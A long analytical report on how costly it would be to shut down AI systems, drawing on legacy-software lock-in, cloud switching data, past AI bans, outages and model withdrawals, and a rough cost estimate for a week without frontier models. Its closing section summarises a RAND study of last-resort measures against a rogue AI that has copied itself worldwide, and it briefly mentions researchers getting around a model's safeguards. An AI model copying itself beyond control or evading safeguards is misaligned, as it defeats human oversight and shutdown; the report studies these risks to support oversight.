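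Economists argue over QWERTY because they want to know whether the market chose the wrong product. That question matters less for shutdowns, because the hospitals in the regulator's case would face the full cost of restoring their old procedures even if adopting the triage model had been the right decision and no better model existed.

### Old systems that agencies want to replace

Old government computer systems are better evidence of lock-in than the keyboard, because the agencies that run them have said they need replacing. Many of these systems use COBOL, a programming language from the late 1950s. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which three of their systems most needed modernising. GAO's *Information Technology* (July 2025) scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, including age, security and cost,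 and identified the 11 worst. Those 11, six of which show lock-in, were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run.

| What the system does | Age of the system | Age of its oldest hardware | Planned completion of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 years | 2 years | No plan |
| Processes taxes | 59 years | 1 year | No date |
| Supports clinical work and patient administration | 55 years | 1 year | 2035 |
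| Processes taxes | 51 years | 6 months | No date |
| Monitors radiation | 51 years | 16 years | December 2028 |
| Helps to operate dams and power plants | 23 years | 23 years | August 2027 |

Four of the six systems run on hardware that is at most two years old. The agencies have evidently had little trouble replacing the machines, but the software has lasted for half a century, presumably along with the procedures staff have built around it.

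Seven of the 11 systems have known security flaws that their agencies cannot fix without modernising the systems. The agencies keep running them because they can hardly stop collecting taxes or paying staff while they build a replacement. Some try to reduce the danger in other ways. One, for example, has disconnected its system from the internet and the rest of its network. Much like the regulator, the agencies know about a danger but have to keep the work going.

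Attempts to replace such systems often fail or take many years. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts over poor planning, high costs and slow progress. It began the fourth in 2017, paused it in April 2023 after veterans and clinicians at the first five medical centres complained that the new system did not meet their expectations, and announced in December 2024 that it would resume. The Federal Aviation Administration judged 105 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable or potentially so. Its replacement projects can take more than 12 years on average once planned.

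Shortages of skills and money are both part of the problem. GAO reports that agencies struggle to find people who know the old programming languages and may have to pay extra for them. In 2015, Department of Defense officials wrote a plan to replace the contract system, but they never carried it out because the department had higher priorities.

These figures probably overstate how hard it is to replace a typical system, because GAO looked for the worst cases. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising 28 of the 65 systems they identified in 2019 as most in need of it, including three of the ten that GAO considered most critical. They worked at the pace their ordinary budgets allowed, and would presumably have moved faster if someone had ordered them to switch the old systems off.

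Private firms also run a lot of old software. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that as much as 70% of the software used by Fortune 500 companies is at least 20 years old. The research firm IDC expects financial institutions to spend about $57 billion on maintaining old payment systems in 2028. Age is weaker evidence of lock-in than GAO's list, though, since firms keep some old programs because they work well.

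### How rarely cloud customers move

Cloud computing is a newer technology and closer to AI. Firms rent computing power, storage and software from large providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, which also sell access to AI models. According to the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year.

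The underlying estimate is lower still, at about 0.1% of customers a year. According to the CMA's *Appendix H*, the authority collected the names and yearly spending of customers who spent over $1,000 a year with any of the three largest providers. It counted a customer as having switched if the customer cut spending with one provider by at least 85% in a year and raised spending with another by at least 60% of the amount cut. On this definition, 41 of 36,310 customers switched in 2020, 38 of 42,325 in 2021 and 41 of 47,031 in 2022. The revenue that moved with them never exceeded 0.13% of the total.

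The CMA regards these figures as underestimates. Its method missed customers who moved to or from smaller providers, and some whose names differed between the providers' records. It also missed moves that took longer than a year, which would matter most among large customers with complicated systems, very few of whom appeared to switch. It is also unclear from the data whether customers who stayed were stuck or satisfied, and customers told the CMA that the cloud providers offered quality and innovation.

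But the CMA did find obstacles to switching. Providers charged fees for moving data out, their services had different features and interfaces, and customers' staff had skills that did not transfer. Many customers thought moving would cost more than it was worth. The CMA concluded that these barriers lock customers into their initial choice of provider.

Some of the obstacles are shrinking. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reported that AWS and Microsoft would stop charging UK customers for moving their data out when they change provider, and would connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA also expected AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of moving, at least to some degree. But customers who move still have to retrain their staff, and in October 2026 the CMA wanted both companies to do more, according to The Indian Express'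 *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

### How AI could become entrenched

Researchers have measured how slowly users leave old software and cloud services. There is much less evidence for AI, and some of the ways it could become entrenched are still conjecture.

The evidence is strongest for contracts and bundles, because AI often reaches firms as part of software they already use. In October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally found that Microsoft's strength in business software comes from barriers to switching. Microsoft increasingly includes its AI assistant, Copilot, in that software, and the CMA plans to examine whether customers can freely choose other AI tools. According to Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026), the CMA is not persuaded that AI will weaken Microsoft's position within five years.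 Microsoft disputes the finding and says customers can use all its products, including Copilot, alongside competing services.

Contracts are probably the least important obstacle to a shutdown. A firm that has paid for three years of a service loses money by leaving early, but a lawful order to stop the service would presumably override the contract. Courts can decide after the shutdown whether the firm or its supplier bears the loss.

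Lost skills are a more serious obstacle because no court can restore them. Researchers have begun to measure what people can still do after losing their AI tools, and GAO's findings on COBOL show that skills in an old technology can become scarce over decades. Kulveit and colleagues go beyond this evidence and predict that firms and workers will stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. If so, returning to the old way of working would start to get harder before anyone had adopted the AI. A nursing school that expected hospitals to automate triage might drop its triage course, and the hospitals would then have to automate because they could not find trained nurses. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that people can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while human expertise takes years of training. A hospital could therefore install a triage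 model much faster than it could go back to nurses.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call the broader possibility that people come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves "enfeeblement". They list it among the risks that don't require any AI system to behave badly. It is a conjecture about whole societies, so a clerk who forgets an ordering procedure is only weak evidence for it.

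AI-written code could become as hard to maintain as old COBOL systems, and much sooner. The old federal systems became hard to maintain as fewer people knew their languages, but people did write them. If an AI system writes a program and nobody studies it, a firm may have a program that no employee has ever understood. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI work will become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. However, the tools that write the code may also help people understand and replace it, as the CMA's comment about coding agents suggests, though that help would be missing if a shutdown included those tools.

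Firms might also build their procedures around one model's quirks. Suppose the triage model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and after watching it for a year the hospital decides that a nurse should call a doctor at 70. Another model might give 55 to a patient the first would score at 70. The hospital would then have to find a new cut-off and check that it was safe, even if the new model was more accurate. The CMA observed this kind of obstacle in cloud services, where providers' interfaces differ. How large it is for AI models is conjecture.

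Links between organisations could be the hardest to undo. Suppose the ambulance service sees that the hospitals use AI, so it stops employing people to phone in patients' details and sends the data straight to the model. The hospitals then close their phone desks. They didn't plan this together, but a hospital that wanted to go back to nurses and telephones would no longer get calls from the ambulance service. Network effects like this are well documented in telecommunications. It is plausible that they will arise between firms using AI, but this is not yet established.

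Because of these links, organisations that adopted AI separately may only be able to give it up together. A hospital that kept its nurses in practice would have less to rebuild, but it would still need the ambulance service to hire callers. A shutdown order would reach all of the organisations on the same day, so no hospital would have to go first. But while they rebuilt their old arrangements, none could rely on a neighbour that was still working normally, and they would all need nurses and callers at once.

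### Changing models is easier than giving up AI

The figures on old software and cloud services cover moves from one supplier or system to another. An agency that replaces a 59-year-old tax system builds a newer computer system rather than going back to paper. If moving between computer systems is so slow, going back to paper would presumably be even slower.

Switching AI models may be much easier than switching tax systems. Many AI models accept requests in ordinary language and return text, so a program built for one model can often use another with few changes. The hospital would still have to adjust its cut-off, but it would not have to rewrite fifty years of code. The CMA also reports that AWS and Microsoft are adopting standards for connecting AI agents to their cloud products, which may eventually make it easier to switch clouds. The cloud figures are therefore a poor guide to how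 often firms would change models, and probably understate it.

The cost of a shutdown depends heavily on whether it covers one model or all of them. In the ordering example, suppose that by year five the firm could switch to an equally good rival model at a cost of 3. If a regulator stops only the firm's current model, the firm will switch, and the stop costs 3. If the regulator stops all such models, the firm has to go back to clerks, and a one-year stop costs 50. With a loss of 100 and a shutdown sure to work, the action threshold is 3% for stopping the single model and 50% for stopping all of them.

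The regulator would get the lower threshold only if the danger were confined to one model. A fault in one company's training data might be, but if the fault came from the way every company trains its models, hospitals that moved to a rival would still have the same problem. The rival must also be independent of the system that has stopped. If the triage model and its replacement ran in the same data centre, cutting the power would stop both.

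Being able to change models easily may also increase dependence on AI in general. Customers who fear being stuck with one supplier have a reason to adopt AI slowly and keep their old procedures working. A hospital that could change suppliers within a month would have less of that fear, and might let its last triage nurses go sooner. Rules that help customers change suppliers could therefore make it easier to stop one model but harder to stop all of them.

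## What has happened when AI tools were suddenly taken away?

The idea that AI gets harder to remove the more people use it is still largely a prediction, but people have suddenly lost AI tools several times since 2023. A regulator blocked a chatbot, servers failed, a government told its staff to stop using one supplier's models, and developers withdrew models from their customers. The disruption was usually small or brief, but nearly everyone affected could turn to another AI tool, and many had used the one they lost for only a few months.

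### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Because the ban was sudden and covered one country, economists could compare Italians with people who still had access. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how Italian users' output changed after the ban, then subtracted the change among Austrian and French users over the same days to remove effects common to all three countries. Their preferred measure of output was whether a user published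 a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. On an average day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation did so. In the first two working days of the ban, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

The paper's abstract describes this as a 50% fall in output, but releases are rare. The same users' total activity did not change significantly, and the ban had no measurable effect on users who listed no organisation.

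Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with one that reaches a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days on either side of the ban. It finds no significant effect on output overall, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code whose faults they couldn't recognise, though they say it may just have been a distraction.

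The newer paper is more reliable because its sample is larger, but it covers only four days. It also measures experience crudely, counting anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Many Italians also seem to have kept using ChatGPT, since searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, jumped after the ban.

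The ban seems to have done more harm to financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) compares Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same firms. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares also widened, a sign of a less efficient market. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports seemed to be written with AI's help, according to detection software, which can make mistakes.

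### When the servers fail

The Italian ban happened only once, in the week before Easter, so something else might have affected Italian output that week. Outages happen at scattered times, so other events are less likely to explain their apparent effects. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied how ChatGPT outages affected the trading of American shares. There were eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours.

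Trading volume fell during the ChatGPT outages, by about 10% of average volume according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and about 6% according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Both articles come from Singapore Management University, where the researchers worked. The decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage and was larger for firms that had just released news. Traders were therefore probably using ChatGPT to interpret information, and could carry on for a while with what they had already read. The study can't show who was using ChatGPT, or what for.

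Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* reports a similar drop of 5.6% in private investors' trading during ChatGPT outages. Less trading is not necessarily a loss to society, since some trades only move money from one investor to another. But Cheng and colleagues also found signs that less information was reaching share prices during outages, which would be a real loss, though a small one over two hours.

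Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, distinguishes using AI to build software from using it to run software. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and matched them with the records of Ethereum, a public blockchain on which automated trading programs, or bots, compete to profit from small price differences. The blockchain records when someone publishes a new bot and when existing bots trade. When AI coding services went down for eight hours, the number of accounts publishing new bots fell to about two thirds of normal that day. It was still at that level two days later and rebounded on the third day. Bots that were already running traded as usual.

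The bots could do without AI because they have to react within milliseconds, and a large language model takes seconds to answer. The blockchain doesn't record which operators use AI or whether they switched to another provider, so the two-thirds figure is an average over people who lost their tools and people who did not.

Programs written with an AI tool keep working after the tool stops, so the collateral harm from shutting it down would build up slowly, as repairs and new projects fell behind. But the triage model in the regulator's case works on every patient who arrives, so losing it would disrupt hospitals within minutes. No study of programmers or share traders measures that kind of disruption.

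### Why short stops are a poor guide to long ones

People adapted to these interruptions within days. The release rate of Italian programmers had recovered by the third working day, and so had the publication of new trading programs after an outage. The possible reasons have different implications for a longer stop. People who evaded the ban with a VPN could have continued only while OpenAI kept running ChatGPT, and people who moved to a rival tool only while that tool was available. People who postponed their work could catch up after two days, but not after a year.

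Short stops also provide little evidence about the cost of restoring an older way of working, because nobody restores it for an afternoon. Take the firm that processes its orders with AI, which in the fifth year would have to spend 40 to bring back its clerks and would lose 10 a year in savings. Suppose it also loses 5 for every week that orders pile up. In a one-week outage, the firm would wait and lose 5. If it expected the stop to last a year, it would bring back the clerks and lose 50, plus whatever it lost while recruiting them. An economist who had seen only the one-week outage might conclude that stops are cheap. Multiplying the one-week loss by 52 would give 260, which is also wrong because the firm would not let orders pile up all year.

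### Do people lose skills?

The restoration cost would be higher if people had lost the skills they needed. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies. In these examinations, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began routinely using AI to spot adenomas in late 2021. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after, more than 1,400 in all.

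Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. That means they found these growths in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. HMP Global Learning Network, which summarises medical research, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

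If AI caused the drop, taking it away would lose more than the improvement it had brought, because these doctors did worse without it than they had before they ever used it. Restoring the old way of working would mean closing that gap too. But the study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI over the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might explain the findings. For example, workloads or patients could have changed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The doctors also kept using AI in other examinations during the second period, so the study does not show how quickly they would have recovered if they had stopped using it altogether. A shutdown would be much more disruptive if recovery took years rather than a month of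 practice.

There is also evidence that people can learn from AI tools. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace even when it went down, perhaps because they had picked up its methods. Finding adenomas and answering customers are such different tasks that both results could easily be right.

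People may also refuse to work without AI even when they still can. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

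The experiment ran into trouble because some programmers did not want to risk having to work without AI. More declined to take part than before, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it thinks the main reason was that programmers now expected more from AI.

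These programmers had a median of ten years' experience and could clearly write code by themselves. Their reluctance is weak evidence of how much output would be lost in a shutdown, especially as METR has found that programmers' own estimates of AI's benefits can be quite unreliable. But it does suggest that an official deciding whether to stop AI coding tools would face opposition from programmers who were sure, rightly or wrongly, that they could not go back.

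### The US government's order against Anthropic

The closest real case to the regulator's is the US government's decision to remove the AI developer Anthropic's Claude models from its offices. In early 2026, federal staff were using the models to write reports, summarise documents and help with programming. Anthropic had offered each agency a year's use for $1, and economists expect introductory discounts like this where customers find it costly to leave. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

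On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology "immediately", but agencies already using it had six months to phase it out, as FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported. Some moved much faster. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff only in December, and within hours of the order it told them it was disabling the tool. The Department of Defense formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March ordered its staff to remove the models "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended on 2 September.

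The order's reach was unclear from the start. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*, a guide for contractors from the law firm Taft, reported Anthropic's view that such a designation could cover only work on defence contracts. The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. In June, for example, researchers at the Department of Commerce tested the safeguards on its newest model.

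On 27 August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She permanently blocked the wider measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon has since said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, without saying when it stopped, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported about eight months after the designation.

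The government therefore removed an AI system it used widely, against the supplier's wishes and while its legal right to do so was in dispute. This is evidence that a determined enough authority can make a lever usable. But officials objected to the limits Anthropic placed on its models and could buy models without those limits from competitors. Many agencies had also used Claude only briefly or as a trial. None of these reports measures how much work the agencies lost.

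A phase-out reduces collateral damage by giving people time to prepare, but it leaves the system running in the meantime. Suppose officials know that a model has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100 within a year. Six more months of use would add an expected loss of about 5, so a six-month phase-out would be worthwhile if it cut the collateral damage from 20 to 10. If the model could cause the loss within days, a six-month phase-out would be pointless.

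### Two models withdrawn from customers

Anthropic had to withdraw two models much more abruptly that summer. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

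The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor. After more testing, Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the one attack demonstration from the research. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

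The government acted on disputed evidence, which the regulator had been unwilling to do. But the order probably did little collateral harm. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, so no hospital could have cut its nursing staff because of it. Customers could also go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. The number of people using a model is therefore a poor guide to how much harm stopping it would do. The law firm Steptoe nonetheless saw the episode as a warning to businesses not to let anything critical depend on a single model.

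OpenAI had a harder time with a model that people had used for longer. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, its previous flagship, from ChatGPT. Some users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days, chief executive Sam Altman had promised to bring the model back. He said that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of its qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", as Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported. Within the week it was a default option for all paying users again, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

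Emotional attachment can therefore make people resist losing a model even if its replacement is better by most measures, as the Effective Altruism Forum post on unplugging AI predicted. But OpenAI had no safety reason for removing GPT-4o, so it lost little by giving in. If it had thought the model was dangerous, it might have held out, and some users might have accepted the decision.

### Other AI was still running

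| What people lost | For how long | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | About four weeks | Claude, Bard and GitHub Copilot, or ChatGPT through a VPN |
| ChatGPT during outages, 2023 | 18 minutes to four hours | Rival chatbots |
| Claude at the US Department of Defense, 2026 | Indefinitely, after a phase-out | Other suppliers' models |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 19 days | Anthropic's older models and rivals' models |
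| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | A few days | GPT-5 |

These withdrawals are evidence of what it costs to stop one model or one supplier. For the firm that processes orders, that cost was 3, while the cost of stopping all such models for a year was 50. Switching to a rival model can also hide a loss of skills. A hospital that moves from one triage model to another never finds out whether its nurses can still sort patients. Lee reports Cheng's view that the failure of one AI tool would not shut down the stock market, because large institutions use several, but this depends on the tools not failing together.

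None of these cases involved several organisations that relied on each other's AI losing it at the same time. The Italian programmer, the share trader and the federal employee all worked in an economy where nearly everyone else's tools still functioned. Suppliers still delivered, and colleagues abroad could help.

The cases may also be a biased sample. Governments and companies are more likely to withdraw a system when they expect the disruption to be tolerable. Those that expect it to be intolerable probably leave the system running and never announce that they considered stopping it. Even many smooth withdrawals would therefore be weak evidence that the hardest ones would go smoothly. Nobody chooses outages, so they avoid this bias, but they tend to be short because engineers repair them as fast as they can.

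## How much damage would a wide shutdown do?

Other AI kept running in all of those cases, so nobody has observed the collateral damage from stopping a leading model everywhere, or from stopping most frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) at once. A rough, indirect estimate is possible using surveys of how many people use AI and evidence from large computing failures, in which many organisations lost a shared service on the same day.

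### Who uses AI

Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because the Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and in November 2025 it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

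Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less than large ones, so the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work for one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Census figures plotted in Poleg's *Data Dashboard*.

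Individuals report more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Some may have used it without their employers' knowledge, though the surveys also differ in their questions and respondents.

Fewer firms have handed tasks over to AI agents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies around the world that already use AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately. The share among all companies must be lower.

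### Why use is not dependence

The Census survey counts a firm as an AI user whether it asked a chatbot to tidy up an advertisement last week or could not take orders without AI. Losing AI would delay the first firm by a few minutes but might force the second to close.

Insurers have the same problem when they try to estimate how much they would have to pay if an AI provider failed. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum point out in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by the risk-modelling company CyberCube, that an insurer can scan a company's systems from outside and learn that it uses Claude, but cannot easily learn what for. The insurer would also need to know which other systems the model can reach, and whether it helps employees or has replaced them. Questionnaires only partly solve this, because firms are changing how they use AI so fast that even honest answers soon go out of date.

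The surveys can also miss indirect dependence. A hairdresser who has never used AI may take card payments through a firm that uses AI to screen them. If the screening stopped and the firm froze payments, the hairdresser would lose money. Laux and colleagues say that thousands of organisations now rely on a handful of models, so many people could be depending on one without knowing it.

### How soon a stop would hurt

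| Use of AI | When a stop would start to hurt | Evidence that a frontier model is indispensable today |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks on payments | Minutes | No direct evidence; older, specialised programs can do much of the work |
| Defence against cyberattacks | Minutes to hours | No direct evidence, though faster attacks are increasing the need |
| Writing and repairing software | Days | Some output fell during bans and outages, then recovered within days |
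| Customer service | Days | Trained staff kept up their pace without AI; the effect on firms that cut staff is unknown |
| Scientific research | Months | No direct evidence |

None of this shows that a frontier model is indispensable in any of the five uses, and the evidence is weakest for the uses where a shutdown would cause harm soonest.

Payment firms have to approve or refuse a transfer while the customer waits, so a failed fraud check causes trouble immediately. But banks were using statistical programs to spot fraud long before chatbots existed, and large language models would be as slow for split-second fraud checks as for the trading bots Wu studied. An order to stop frontier models might therefore leave most fraud checks running, while an order to stop "all AI" could shut them down too, so the harm would depend heavily on the order's wording.

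Cyber defence is more worrying because attackers use AI too. Laux and colleagues report that the time attackers need to exploit a newly found software flaw has fallen from months to hours. If a shutdown took away the defenders' models, attackers could still run models whose weights are public. The Indian Express (2026) reports that an abrupt shutdown could allow cyberattacks and disrupt daily life because power grids and financial systems are so interconnected, but it does not estimate the cost.

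Finished software would keep running after a shutdown, so customer service would probably suffer sooner than programming. The support agents who kept up their pace without an AI assistant still had their jobs, but a company that had replaced its agents with a chatbot would have nobody to answer customers.

Researchers could go back to older methods, and hardly anyone else would notice in the first week. The harm would come later, for example if a medicine reached patients a year late. That harm could be very large, but it would give officials little reason to hesitate over a short shutdown.

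### Two computing failures

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the computers needed repair by hand, which took days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

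The Amazon Web Services (AWS) failure of October 2025 did less damage. It began at a group of data centres in Virginia, with a fault in the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Services such as the payment app Venmo and the doorbell company Ring went down for several hours, and Amazon took 15 hours to restore everything. CyberCube put the insured loss at about $40 million (Insurance Journal, 2025). The total loss must have been larger, because cyber insurance typically covers an interruption only after the first eight to twelve hours.

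A longer cloud failure could cost much more. Insurance Journal (2019) reported on a study of 23 possible disasters for cyber insurers. The most expensive was a long outage at a leading cloud provider, at $14.3 billion. Firms have moved much more of their work to the cloud since then.

A deliberate AI shutdown would be less harmful than these failures in some ways. The CrowdStrike update disabled computers, and the AWS fault cut customers off from their data. If a regulator stopped a model, its customers could still start their computers and read their records. Officials could also give notice, choose a quiet weekend or exempt hospitals, if the danger allowed it. Restarting a model would not require repairing millions of machines by hand.

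Engineers repair an outage as fast as they can, whereas a shutdown would last until somebody decided the model was safe. During an outage, customers can often turn to another provider, but if officials stopped most frontier models, the remaining providers might not have enough computers to serve everyone. It is also unclear who would pay for the losses. Laux and colleagues count losing access to an AI service among the events insurers should prepare for, but say much existing cover does not mention AI.

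### What a week without frontier models might cost

There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of stopping frontier models for a week. The closest figures are for other events. Jackson, for example, cites his earlier work with David Frelinger, which describes AI incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars, but those losses would come from AI misbehaving, not from switching it off.

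A crude estimate for the United States can start from the share of people who use AI at work. Suppose they all lose their frontier models for a week and become somewhat less productive. Some firms' automated processes may also stop altogether, and their customers and suppliers may lose money as a result.

| Assumption | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output in one week | $600 billion | $600 billion | Rounded from about $31 trillion a year |
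| Share of output from people who use generative AI for work | 41% | 41% | Survey figure in Allen, assuming users produce as much as other workers |
| How much less those people produce | 1% | 10% | Guess |
| Share of output from firms that use AI | 32% | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, assuming output matches employment |
| Share of those firms' output that stops altogether | None | 5% | Guess |
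| Lost work that people make up later | Half | None | Guess |
| Extra loss elsewhere for each dollar lost directly | None | $1 | Guess |
| **Total cost of the week** | **About $1 billion** | **About $70 billion** | |

In the low case, AI users produce $2.5 billion less and make up half of it later. In the high case, they produce $24.6 billion less and stopped processes cost another $9.6 billion. Knock-on losses then double the total to $68.4 billion, about 11% of a week's output. Parametrix's loss figure for the CrowdStrike failure is towards the lower end of this range, though it covers only 500 companies.

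The high case is more than fifty times the low one, and almost all of the difference comes from the guesses. The low case is plausible if most people can use an older or smaller model for a week, and the high case is plausible if officials stop those models too. The survey figures cover all AI or all generative AI, including tools that do not use a frontier model, so they overstate how many people a shutdown of only frontier models would affect. But the figures are months old, and use has probably grown since.

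Knock-on losses are the hardest to estimate. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that failures in complex systems with little slack interact in ways nobody can foresee, and expects AI agents to make such systems even more complex. Perrow was writing about accidents, but the effects of a planned shutdown of an agent that orders parts for a factory could spread in the same way. Regulators could find out more by asking firms what they would do without AI for a week, or by having some of them try it.

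The estimate leaves out deaths, harm in other countries and any fall in the stock market. It is also a poor guide to the cost of a longer shutdown, as is any estimate for a short one. If a hospital could not sort its patients without a model, any resulting deaths, the most important harm, would be missing from the table.

Even so, the decision depends heavily on what people do without AI. Suppose a week-long shutdown would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The shutdown would be justified if the probability of catastrophe were above about 0.1% in the low case, or 7% in the high case. A regulator who put the probability at 3% should therefore order the shutdown in the low case but not in the high case. To know which case applied, the regulator would need to learn more about how hospitals, banks and other firms would cope.

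### The widest levers

Stopping the companies that run frontier models would not be enough if a dangerous system had already copied itself to computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three last resorts that the United States could try alone and at short notice: using nuclear explosions high above the Earth to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system.

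Nuclear explosions would do massive damage to power supplies and other essential services, and could provoke nuclear retaliation. Vermeer thinks they would probably appeal only in the most extreme circumstances, especially since nobody knows how much of the equipment a rogue AI relied on would survive. Shutting down the internet would also cripple essential services, and it probably would not fully work because the network has so many alternative routes. Specialised AI programs would do less damage to infrastructure, but they are still speculative and could themselves escape control.

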